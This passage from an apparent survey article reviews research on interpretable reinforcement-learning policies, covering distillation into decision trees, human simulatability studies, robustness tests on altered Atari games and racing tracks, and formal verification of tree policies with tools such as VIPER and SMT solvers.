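To get enough policies to compare, Kohler and colleagues used distillation, which means they trained small policies to copy neural networks that others had already trained on 16 tasks. In the version that worked best on the simulated robots, the small policy acts, the original network (the expert) gives the action it would have taken in each state the small policy reaches, and the small policy trains on those actions. Copying only the expert's own runs worked less well, probably because a small policy's mistakes take it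 to states that the expert never visits.

The small policies were linear formulas like the one above, decision trees, "oblique" trees whose branches test weighted sums, and neural networks with few neurons. Of the roughly 40,000 policies, about 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and only 400 for four Atari games.

### A deep tree and a small network

The two measures can rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, the decision tree for the ring of ten computers reaches each decision in ten questions but contains 1,023 questions and 1,024 leaves in total.

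By comparison, a neural network with ten inputs, four hidden neurons and eleven outputs, one for each action, has 44 parameters in its first layer (10 × 4 + 4) and 55 in its second (4 × 11 + 11), or 99 in total. To make one decision, it performs 80 multiplications and additions in the first layer, checks whether each of the four results is negative, performs 88 more in the second layer, and makes ten comparisons to find the highest score.

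| | Deep tree | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to work out one action | 10 | 182 |
| Items in the whole policy | 2,047 | 99 |

The tree is about 18 times better on the first measure, and the network is about 21 times better on the second. Kohler and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement. In their experiments, trees took less time than neural networks, but a network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

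The tree is clearly better for checking one surprising decision. A person could search for every leaf with the action "reboot machine 3" and read off the conditions, although this might take all afternoon. The same person could read all 99 of the network's parameters in a few minutes, but still not know when it reboots machine 3.

Computer time is also an imperfect guide to human effort. A processor multiplies two decimals about as fast as it compares them, but most people find the comparison far easier, so the measure probably understates the advantage of trees for someone working by hand. Neither measure depends on what the inputs mean, so a tree that tests "distance to the ball" gets nearly the same score as one that tests "feature 12".

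### No type of policy is best everywhere

For each task, Kohler and colleagues took the highest-scoring policy of each type and ran it for another 100 episodes. On both measures, a neural network gave the best trade-off between reward and simplicity in LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft gently, and a tree gave the best trade-off in Pong.

Simplicity didn't always reduce reward. On LunarLander, policies could be made simpler up to a point without losing reward, and in Pong only the simpler policies solved the game. The researchers suggest that limiting complexity can stop a policy from fitting accidental details of its training data.

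The researchers who studied driving also tested trees on LunarLander, with a small formula at each leaf instead of a fixed action. Their best tree had 165 parameters and scored 300.5, about the same as the 298.5 scored by a network with 68,610 parameters. When they allowed only one input in each formula, the tree shrank to 69 parameters and scored 190.1, just below the 200 that counts as a successful landing.

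Large inputs seem to be the main obstacle for small policies. Small policies solved Pong, which has 20 numbers in its state, and a simulated robot running task with 17, but none solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. When Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict the two measures from features of each task, the number of state dimensions accounted for 81% of the model's predictive importance for time and 36% for size. A different training method might still find a small policy that can play Seaquest, since they tried only about a hundred policies per Atari game, all trained to imitate an expert.

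As with the rules extracted from the Pong network, a distilled policy can behave quite differently from the network it copies. On one LunarLander agent, Qian and colleagues made a tree that chose the same action as the original network in 78% of states but earned only 46% of its return. Another simple model agreed with the network in 73% of states and earned almost twice the network's return. Such differences matter less if the tree replaces the network, as in Kohler and colleagues' experiments, because the only consequence is then a loss of reward.

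### What can people work out by hand?

The most direct test of simulatability is to give people a policy and ask them what it will do. In the driving study, 34 participants took this kind of test. Each saw a tree, a set of written rules extracted from a tree, and a neural network. For each one, they had to calculate the car's acceleration and lane change for three different sets of inputs.

People were significantly more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were also significantly faster with the tree and the written rules than with the network, and rated both as easier to interpret. The tree and the rules didn't differ significantly, so the benefit didn't seem to come from the diagram. Practice didn't improve accuracy, which was highest on the first attempt. The researchers suggest that people got tired or that the first questions were easier. A picture of the traffic didn't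 help significantly either.

This is good evidence that people find trees easier to calculate with. It doesn't show that they understood the driving, because someone could follow every branch correctly without asking whether the resulting lane change was sensible.

In a study of Ms. Pac-Man, Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree would choose in four situations, and then to rate how much they trusted it. The tree's inputs were numbers from inside a neural network rather than game objects such as ghosts or pellets. In one question, feature 2 was 6,187.522, feature 4 was 765.015 and feature 12 was 6,892.513.

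These questions fit the tree in an earlier version of the work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025), but not the tree in the 2026 paper, which begins by testing feature 13. The 2025 tree checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, then whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. All three are true here, so the answer is action 7. A participant could answer correctly without knowing whether a ghost was about to catch Ms. Pac-Man.

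The study charts the answers to each question but reports no overall accuracy, and it had no comparison group with a different kind of policy. Even a perfect score would show only that people can compare pairs of numbers. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning and plan to look for ones that do.

### Does seeing the policy help people work with it?

Two studies tested whether a readable policy makes an agent a better teammate. The first, *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), used the building game Minecraft and a robot that followed hand-written decision trees with four leaves each. Forty-eight people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. Seeing the tree helped them understand how the robot made decisions and predict what it would do next. A short phrase describing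 the robot's current decision helped significantly only with understanding.

The researchers then asked 30 other people to build a house with the robot as quickly as possible. The 13 slower players finished sooner when they saw the short phrases than when they saw the tree or nothing. The 17 faster players took longer when they had any explanation, perhaps because reading it distracted them. The tree gave people the best understanding when they were watching, but it didn't help them build faster.

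Participants rated the robot that displayed its tree as more intelligent than the one that displayed nothing, although both ran the same program. Such ratings are therefore poor evidence that a readable policy is a better one.

The second study, *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), used trees that had learned from reward. Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played a cooking game with an AI partner for four rounds in each of two kitchens. One group could see the partner's tree between rounds, and another played with the same partner without seeing it. Seeing the tree did not measurably improve the team's score. The trees had only two and three leaves, so complexity can't explain this result.

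A third group could edit the tree between rounds. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, this group did significantly better than the group that could only view the tree. Participants already familiar with decision trees also improved more in that kitchen. Being able to edit a readable policy may therefore help people more than just being able to inspect it.

The best partner overall was a neural network that nobody could inspect, but it was also a stronger player than the tree, averaging 295 points to the tree's 171 in simulated games in the optional kitchen. Comparing the two therefore isn't a fair test of readability. It is much fairer to compare people who could see the tree with people who played with the same tree without seeing it, though with ten people in each group, that comparison could easily have missed a small benefit.

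### Can people recognize an unsafe specification?

Safety usually depends on whether any bad outcome is possible, which is harder to work out than a single action. Siu and colleagues tested whether people could make this judgment from specifications, which state precisely what a system must always or never do. Their 62 participants saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to avoid the red players, reach a flag and bring it home. Each participant judged 30 specifications, deciding whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

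On average, people were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

People were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. Suppose the specification is "never enter a red player's square, and reach the flag within 20 steps". A person might imagine an agent that does this and then carries the flag home, but overlook one that reaches the flag and stays there, which also meets the specification but doesn't win.

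Rewriting the formulas in English or as decision trees made no significant difference, although people preferred the English. Training helped only a little. Knowing more about formal methods was only weakly correlated with higher scores (0.28). The 13 people who called themselves familiar with the subject were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The study didn't test learned policies, and its participants were new to the task. They also had no software to search for counterexamples, which a professional might use. Still, the game was much simpler than most real systems, and the red players didn't move. If people tend to approve unsafe rules in this game, it would be risky to rely on them to find faults by reading a longer policy.

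### Can computer measures replace tests with people?

Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. If so, researchers could skip most user studies, which are expensive and would be infeasible for 40,000 policies.

The agreement is narrower than this suggests, because the cited user studies concern classifiers, which sort cases into categories, for example by predicting what a protein does. Unlike a classifier's answer, a policy's action changes the next state it has to deal with, so someone can understand every step and still fail to foresee the outcome. Kohler and colleagues partly address this by also adding up the computing time over a whole episode, which didn't change the trade-offs. But that measures how much a person would have to calculate, not whether they could predict the result.

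The agreement with earlier studies also depends on the measure. Those studies found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. Computing time supports this, but the network sometimes scores better on size. Kohler and colleagues explain the size result by citing Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to grasp than a deep tree, but that argument is not an experimental finding. Because the two measures can disagree, a user study that favored either type of policy would seem to confirm one of them. Kohler and colleagues also found that larger and slower networks take longer to verify formally, but this compares one computer measurement with another.

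The experiments on policies support a more limited claim. People calculated faster with trees in the driving study, which is consistent with the time measure. In the cooking study, seeing trees with two or three leaves didn't help teamwork, even though such trees would score very well on either measure. In the capture-the-flag study, neither a specification's length nor its nesting depth significantly predicted whether people judged it correctly, though all the specifications were fairly short.

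The right test also depends on the reader. Glanois and colleagues point out that an engineer, an end user and a legislator may find different things intelligible, but a policy's size in bytes is the same for all of them. Automated measures are sensible for narrowing thousands of policies down to a few. But to show that inspectors would catch a dangerous policy, researchers need to give them a mixture of safe and dangerous policies and count how many they classify correctly. Siu and colleagues did this for specifications, but none of these experiments did it for policies.

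## Do structured agents fail less when the environment changes?

Testers can also find a policy's faults without reading it, by changing the environment and watching the agent. Structured agents often cope better with changes that their structure was designed to ignore, such as new colors or a shifted picture, but their advantage is much less consistent with other changes. Some of the best-known evidence for programmatic policies came from unequal comparisons, in which the programs and the neural networks received different information or drove at different speeds.

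### What average reward hides

An agent in use will meet conditions that were rare or missing in training, such as roadworks or a dirty camera lens. Suppose a policy earns 100 points in an ordinary episode and nothing when some unusual condition holds. If the condition holds in a share $p$ of episodes, the average return is

$$J = (1-p)\cdot 100 + p\cdot 0$$

With $p = 0.001$ in training, the average is 99.9 and the policy looks nearly perfect. In an environment where $p = 0.5$, the average is 50, and if each failure is a collision, half of all trips end in one. If $p$ is zero in training, the average doesn't measure how the policy behaves under that condition, however many episodes the agent plays.

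The shortcut in Pong could go unnoticed for this reason, because the enemy's paddle always followed the ball in training.

A lower score after a change doesn't always mean the agent has a fault, though. If a tester doubled the speed of the ball, even an agent that tracked it correctly would probably lose points, and so would a person.

### Making the games easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by looking for changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder. They built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the game's memory during play. In Pong, for example, it freezes the enemy's paddle whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross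 a busy road, it can stop all the cars.

The researchers took agents trained only on the original games, most for 200 million frames, and tested them on the variations without further training. The table gives scores before and after each change for three standard learning algorithms that work from pixels.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, enemy freezes | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
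| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing, player colored red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner, enemy flyers held still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

In Kangaroo, agents can earn points by punching monkeys. When the monkeys were removed, the agents scored almost nothing, even though the path to the joey was clear. Some changes raised the agents' scores, as in Star Gunner.

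To check that the variations weren't harder than they looked, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation of each. The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. Average scores were higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. They were lower in the other two, where the variation isn't an obvious simplification. The drop was slight in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and clear in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

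Everyone played the variation last, so practice may have raised their scores on it. People could also keep learning during the final 15 minutes, while the agents' weights were fixed. The study's evidence that most of the variations aren't harder is therefore stronger than its evidence of how much better people adapt than agents.

For each agent, the researchers measured the change in its score relative to random play:

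$$\text{change} = \frac{(S_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (S_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{\lvert S_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}} \rvert}$$

$S$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the score of random play, in the new and old versions of the game. If random play scored −20 in both versions of Pong, PPO's fall from 18 to −15 would leave it 5 points above random instead of 38, a change of −87%. IMPALA lost more than 50% on 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel algorithms did worse.

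### Which changes did object-based agents survive?

Blüml and colleagues ran the same tests on several agents that receive information about objects. Color changes had very little effect on them. In Boxing, an agent whose input marks only where the objects are scored 96 whether or not the player was red, while the pixel agent trained with the same algorithm fell from 99 to −1. The first agent did not have to learn to ignore color, because its input contains none.

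Most changes to the gameplay still hurt the object-based agents. In Freeway, the scores of two agents fell from 33 to 0 when the cars stopped, a bigger drop than the PPO-trained pixel agent's. SCoBots, which choose moves with a decision tree over named quantities, were hurt least, losing less than 30% of their score on 9 of the 15 games.

The PPO pixel agent is a fairer comparison for SCoBots than IMPALA, which lost over 50% on 10 games, because SCoBots also learn with PPO and IMPALA uses a different algorithm. SCoBots generally lost less than the PPO pixel agent. However, percentage losses can make a weak agent look better than a strong one. If random play scores zero, an agent that falls from 20 points to 16 loses 20%, while one that falls from 100 to 60 loses 40% but still scores nearly four times as much.

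Blüml and colleagues interpret the losses as evidence that the agents had learned shortcuts. The other experiments on the enemy's paddle in Pong support this. The Freeway result is less clear because the agents had never seen a road full of stationary cars, and a network's output can be more or less arbitrary when its input is unlike anything in training. The two failures may need different repairs. A designer can delete a misleading cue from the input, as Delfosse and colleagues did in Pong, whereas an agent that has never seen a stationary car probably needs more varied training.

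### Choosing the right coordinates

An object list usually gives each object's position on the screen. ORBiT instead gives positions and velocities relative to an anchor object, such as the player, so its input stays the same when the whole scene shifts. Derstroff and colleagues compared these inputs on 13 Atari games, using both a simple network and a transformer, which uses attention to combine information about objects. They also trained an agent on pixels.

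In the table, a normalized score of 0 means random play and 1 means human play. "Picture shifted" means that the researchers moved the game within the frame without cutting anything off. "Game variations" are ten HackAtari changes, each to a different game.

| Input and network | Normalized score | Loss, picture shifted | Loss, game variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |
| Screen positions, simple network | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
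| Screen positions, transformer | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Relative positions, simple network | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Relative positions, transformer (ORBiT) | 1.10 | about 1% | 4% |

Object lists alone didn't help. The transformer with screen positions had perfect information about every object, yet it scored below the agent that worked from pixels. Switching to relative positions doubled its score. An agent given screen positions has to learn that a cauldron just to its right calls for the same move at the top of the screen as at the bottom.

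The near-zero losses on shifted pictures follow from the invariance proof, and the small losses that remain are chance variation between episodes. The results on game variations are more surprising, because the pixel agent lost only 7%, hardly more than ORBiT. The pixel agents of Blüml and colleagues failed badly on many game variations, but the two studies mostly used different ones. An agent's apparent robustness therefore depends heavily on which changes the tester chooses.

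These failures are hard to predict, as the results in Pong show. When Derstroff and colleagues hid the enemy's paddle, both agents that used screen positions fell from 18 points to about −20, so they had evidently learned the shortcut. The agents that used relative positions were unaffected, even though their object list still included the enemy and the invariance proof doesn't rule out the shortcut. The pixel agent scored 17 both times, whereas the pixel agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested fell to about the level of random play. Derstroff and colleagues don't explain the difference, so testers would have to check each new pixel agent for the fault.

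The 4% figure also barely reflects ORBiT's failure in Ms. Pac-Man, where its average score fell from 2,449 to 214 when the maze was changed. The summary figures are interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of the results, so a large drop in one game out of ten hardly affects them. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, since one extreme game could otherwise dominate the average, but it discards the worst results, which matter most for judging safety. The overall score of 1.10 needs similar care, because ORBiT's average was higher than the pixel agent's in only four of the 13 games (Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Tennis), though in those four it was far higher.

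Derstroff and colleagues also tested how much the choice of anchor matters. In Tag, a simple game, the player must catch a moving target while ignoring other moving objects. The table gives the number of catches in 500 steps.

| Positions relative to | Catches |
|---|---|
| The player | 22.4 |
| The target | 20.7 |
| A fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| An irrelevant moving object | 0.7 |
| Nothing (screen positions) | 1.8 |

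Two of the four anchors did not help, although the invariance proof applies equally to all of them. Subtracting the position of a fixed landmark changes every coordinate by a constant, so the agent still has to learn the same response separately at each place in the arena. The right anchor also kept performance steady when the number of irrelevant objects changed. The agent had trained with five and did equally well with none or ten.

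The researchers had to choose the anchor by hand, using what they knew about each game. If a designer chose badly in a new task, the mathematical guarantee would still hold, but the anchor might help very little.

### When the agent has to find the objects itself

ORBiT read its objects from the game's memory. A robot with a camera can't do that, so researchers have tried to train networks to identify objects from images. A common method gives the network a fixed number of "slots", each a list of numbers, and makes them compete to account for different parts of the image. Ideally, each slot ends up describing one object.

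*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tested slots in a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions. In one task, the system had to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The researchers kept the prediction method and the planner fixed and varied only how cleanly the slots separated the objects. Cleaner separation correlated with more successful planning (0.96 on one measure) until the gains leveled off. A version with clean slots succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 74.7% for one whose slots mixed objects with the background.

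Nazirjonov and colleagues then changed the scene and compared the clean version of the slot system with DINO-WM and LeWM, two systems that don't divide the scene into objects. When objects changed color, the slot system did best, DINO-WM did somewhat worse, and LeWM's performance collapsed. The slot system and DINO-WM both build on similar features from large pretrained vision networks, whereas LeWM learns its visual features from scratch. The researchers conclude that the pretrained features, which DINO-WM uses without any slots, are probably the main source of the robustness.

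All three systems failed when the researchers changed an object's shape. A block with a different shape moves differently when pushed, so a system can separate it perfectly from the background and still predict its motion wrongly. The researchers also tested a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, but random actions succeed 48% of the time, so the results are weaker evidence about planning.

Slots have also shown some promise on a real robot. In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) trained policies to imitate human demonstrations, which is not reinforcement learning, and tested them with new lighting, textures and clutter. They report that policies using slots were much more robust than those using standard image features. On the real arm, the best slot policy succeeded 56% of the time, but an older kind of image network, trained on ordinary photographs,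 did about equally well.

In heavy clutter, the slots tended to merge, so one slot described two objects. This could be a serious problem for safety rules written in terms of objects. A rule such as "keep the gripper 5 cm from the glass" needs the glass's position, and a slot that describes both the glass and the plate beside it doesn't give that position.

A stronger claim for object representations is that they help with new combinations of familiar things. Someone who has seen red cubes and blue spheres can easily recognize a blue cube. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about computer-generated images, so their results concern vision, not control. They reserved 20% of the possible combinations of properties for testing and made the problem harder by training on fewer of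 the remaining combinations.

The table gives accuracy on one of the three image collections. The first number in each cell is for ordinary image features, and the second is for slots built from the same features.

| Network that answers the questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 69.5% / 76.5% | 58.8% / 71.1% | 50.0% / 55.6% |
| Larger | 85.4% / 82.5% | 70.3% / 73.3% | 55.4% / 55.5% |

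Slots helped most when the answering network was small. The larger network did worse with slots at the easy level and almost the same at the hard one. On the other two collections, it gained at most 0.4 percentage points from slots and sometimes did worse with them. Slots also helped more when there were fewer training images.

Kapl and colleagues tested a model that received the true properties of every object. It still became clearly less accurate on new combinations as the number of training combinations fell. A network with perfect information about the objects may therefore use it incorrectly in unfamiliar cases.

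### Are programs more robust than networks?

Several papers have reported that programmatic policies work in new situations where neural networks fail. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) reexamined these results and found that much of the difference had causes other than the policies being programs.

One of the original experiments used a racing simulator. Programs trained on one track could drive on others, while networks crashed. But the programs had also driven more slowly on the training tracks, and a slow car is more likely to survive an unfamiliar bend. To test this explanation, Rajabpour and colleagues trained networks with a more cautious reward. At each step, the reward was

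$$\beta\, V\cos\theta - \lvert V\sin\theta\rvert - V\lvert d\rvert$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ the distance from the center line. For a car pointing straight along the track, this simplifies to $V(\beta - \lvert d\rvert)$. The original reward had $\beta = 1$, so at $d = 0.6$ the car still gained by going faster. The cautious reward had $\beta = 0.5$, so at the same distance extra speed cost points. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds, or the average distance at which the car crashed.

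| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed at 1,608 m | 1:48 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed at 1,902 m | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed at 1,688 m | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed at 3,232 m | 2:46 |

Of the cautious networks that learned to complete G-Track-1, 76% could also complete G-Track-2 and 69% could complete E-Road. All the cautious networks that learned Aalborg could drive both its test tracks. Networks can therefore transfer to new tracks without being turned into programs.

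These percentages leave out the networks that never learned the training track. Only 4 of 15 networks learned Aalborg, and only 13 of 30 learned G-Track-1. About a third of all the networks trained on G-Track-1 could therefore drive G-Track-2, while all three programs could. The figures for the original reward came from the earlier paper, so training may have differed in more than the reward.

Speed doesn't fully explain the difference in transfer either. On G-Track-1, the programs were 16 seconds faster than the cautious networks and still transferred. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that faster programs would crash too, but they didn't test this.

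The other main experiment used Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. The programs could check only a few facts, such as whether the next cell was clear and whether a marker was present. One of the networks they were compared with took the whole grid as input. When the grid grew from at most 12 × 12 cells to 100 × 100, that network's input changed greatly, while the programs' inputs stayed much the same.

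Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same few facts that the programs receive, plus its last action. The last action matters because a robot going up a staircase can have the same view as one coming down. Each cell of the table gives the average return on small grids, then on 100 × 100 grids. The best possible return is 1.

| Task | Program | Network, whole grid | Network with memory, few facts | Small network, few facts and last action |
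|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stair climber | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.13 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Top-off | 0.81 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.01 | 0.63 / 0.15 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.36 / 0.37 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.02 | 0.59 / 0.04 |

The small network matched the programs on two tasks and easily beat them on two others. No method worked on large grids in Harvester. The more complicated network with memory received only the same few facts but usually failed, so restricting the input wasn't sufficient, and the network also had to be simple enough to train.

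The original comparison changed both the form of the policy and its input, and researchers attributed the result to the form. But choosing a few relevant facts as input also builds in knowledge about the problem. The Karel results suggest that the useful structure was in the input, where a neural network can benefit from it as much as a program can, so they don't count against structured priors in general.

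Programs did have one advantage in a third task, where a car has to leave a parking space. The gap between the neighboring cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in testing. The programs' success rate fell from 26% in training to 16% in testing, while the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. The networks were still slightly better on average in the tighter spaces, but their training results greatly overstated how well they would do there. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did.

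Rajabpour and colleagues argue that researchers should look for tasks that need a program, and propose a large maze with few walls. A language model wrote a program that solved the maze at 20 × 20 and 100 × 100, while networks with memory scored about 0.1 at both sizes. This comparison has a similar flaw to the Karel one, but here the flaw favors the program. The program reads the full map of walls and the goal's position, whereas the task was meant for an agent that senses only the cells around it.

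### What a robustness test can establish

A failed test can show what an agent relies on without anyone reading its network. If an agent's performance collapses when the enemy's paddle disappears, the agent wasn't simply watching the ball. Such tests work equally well on policies that are impossible to read, and they can refute a plausible explanation of a policy that seems clear.

A passed test establishes much less. Blüml and colleagues played 30 episodes of each variation. If an agent got through 30 independent episodes without a failure, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, since

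$$(1 - 0.095)^{30} \approx 0.05$$

so an agent that failed 9.5% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing. Even that limit applies only to the variation in the test. ORBiT lost nothing in Freeway when the cars stopped, but that gave no warning of its collapse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze.

Most of these experiments also measured reward rather than harm. In Freeway, for example, a chicken that never leaves the pavement is safe but scores zero. The racing experiment is more useful because it recorded crashes. Rewarding more cautious driving seems to have helped networks avoid crashes without any change to the form of the policy.

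## What can be proved about a policy written as a tree or program?

An agent that passes every test can still fail in an untested state. Formal verification can rule this out by proving that the agent behaves correctly in every state within a stated range. When the policy is a small decision tree, software can often prove facts about its individual decisions in seconds. To prove that the agent stays safe over time, researchers also need a model of the environment, and the tree form then helps much less. Researchers have also proved safety over time for ordinary neural networks, so verification doesn't require a readable policy.

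Most work on readable policies concerns trees. It also applies to programs made only of if-then rules, with no loops or memory, because every such program has an equivalent tree.

### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s. Every 0.5 seconds it measures the gap and follows a decision tree with a single test, where it brakes if the gap is at most 16 m and otherwise carries on. Braking slows the car by 5 m/s every second.

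Some questions concern the policy alone, such as whether the tree always brakes when the gap is 12 m or less. Anyone can confirm that it does by reading the tree, without knowing anything about the car.

Whether the car can hit the wall is a closed-loop question, meaning that it concerns the policy and the environment together. The answer depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the time between decisions. In the worst case, the gap is just over 16 m at one decision. The car travels another 5 m before the next decision and starts to brake at just over 11 m. Its stopping distance is

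$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 \text{ m}$$

so it stops with about 1 m to spare. This proves that the car is safe if it starts more than 16 m from the wall.

With a threshold of 14 m, the tree still brakes at every gap of 12 m or less. But the car may now not start to brake until the gap is just over 9 m, and then hit the wall at about 3 m/s. The same thing can happen with the 16 m threshold if the sensor overstates the gap by 2 m, because it then reads 16 m when the true gap is 14 m. To be safe, the threshold must be at least 15 m plus the sensor's largest overstatement.

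Random tests could easily miss such a fault. With a threshold of 14 m, the car crashes from about one in five starting positions. With a threshold of 14.99 m, it crashes from one in 500, so a hundred random tests would probably produce no crash.

Verification software can find the worst case by following sets of states. Suppose the car starts 20 to 25 m away. At the next decision the gap is between 15 and 20 m, and the tree splits this range at 16 m. If the gap is below 16 m, the car brakes. Otherwise it carries on until the gap is between 11 and 15 m and then brakes. By following these two ranges, the software covers all of the infinitely many starting positions between 20 and 25 m.

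This gets harder with more variables, because the exact sets quickly become complicated and the software has to use simpler shapes that contain them. Suppose one braking car is 6 m from the wall at 7 m/s and another is 2 m away at 3 m/s. Both can stop in time. A box that records only the range of gaps and the range of speeds also includes a car 2 m away at 7 m/s, which would crash. The proof then fails, although neither actual car is in danger. Such methods can raise false alarms, but if they find no danger, the policy is safe in the model.

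### Copying a network into a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the algorithm that later produced the decision trees in the SCoBot experiments. VIPER distills a trained neural network into a tree over several rounds. The network plays the first round and the latest tree plays the others, but the tree always learns from the actions the network would choose. VIPER then keeps the best tree.

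A small tree can't copy every decision, so VIPER concentrates on those that matter most. It samples each recorded state $s$ in proportion to

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return the network can expect from that state and $\min_a Q^*(s,a)$ is the return after the worst possible action. If a pole is about to fall, the right action might lead to a return of 100 and the wrong one to 5, for a weight of 95. If the pole is upright and still, the two returns might be 100 and 99, for a weight of 1. In Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the same approach without the weights needed 7,967.

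Bastani and colleagues then checked several trees, all of which had earned the maximum reward.

| Task | Tree size | What they proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | At five chosen states, small changes to the input don't change the action | under 3 s per state |
| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes | The player never loses (after a repair) | under 5 s |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
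| Cart-pole, balancing | 3 nodes, with formulas at the leaves | The system returns to balance after a small disturbance | 3.9 s |

The Atari result concerns single decisions, so it doesn't show that the tree wins the game. The researchers couldn't prove that it wins because they had no model of the game's dynamics.

They therefore wrote a simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves up or down by at least 1 unit per step, so a ball that starts in the top half must return there within 40 steps unless the paddle misses it. If the tree never misses within 40 steps of any such start, it never loses, because the same argument applies again each time the ball returns to the top half.

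To check this, the researchers used an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. They used it to search for a game in which the player loses, and it found one, even though the tree had earned the maximum score in all 50 test games. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it.

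The researchers found the part of the tree that chose the bad action and added a question at the top to override it. Making the paddle one unit longer also worked. After either repair, the solver proved that the player never loses. The first repair shows a benefit of a readable policy, because the researchers could correct one decision without retraining.

The original network did not make this mistake. VIPER introduced it when copying the network into a tree, though the network may have had other faults that nobody found. A proof about the tree therefore doesn't cover the network it imitates. If engineers verified the tree and then installed the network because it scored slightly better, they would have no guarantee. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a network into a tree that computes exactly the same function, so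 a proof about either one covers both.

The cart-pole proofs are narrow. The proof that the pole stays up covers only ten steps of a 200-step task and uses a linear approximation of the physics. For the balancing task, the first tree got a perfect score without being stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The researchers then trained another tree to copy a classical controller and proved it stable for states close to balance. In those states the tree uses only one of its leaves, which is a single linear formula, so the proof is essentially about a linear controller.

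### Why single decisions are easier to check in a tree

Bastani and colleagues also compared how long it takes to check their Atari tree and a neural network. They tested the network at five states with a verifier called Reluplex, which took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds at four of them and did not finish within an hour at the fifth. Kohler and colleagues object that the two tests used very different software, so the times may partly reflect the quality of the programs.

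A mathematical result in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) avoids this objection. It describes how the computation needed to answer a question about a model grows with the model's size, for models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

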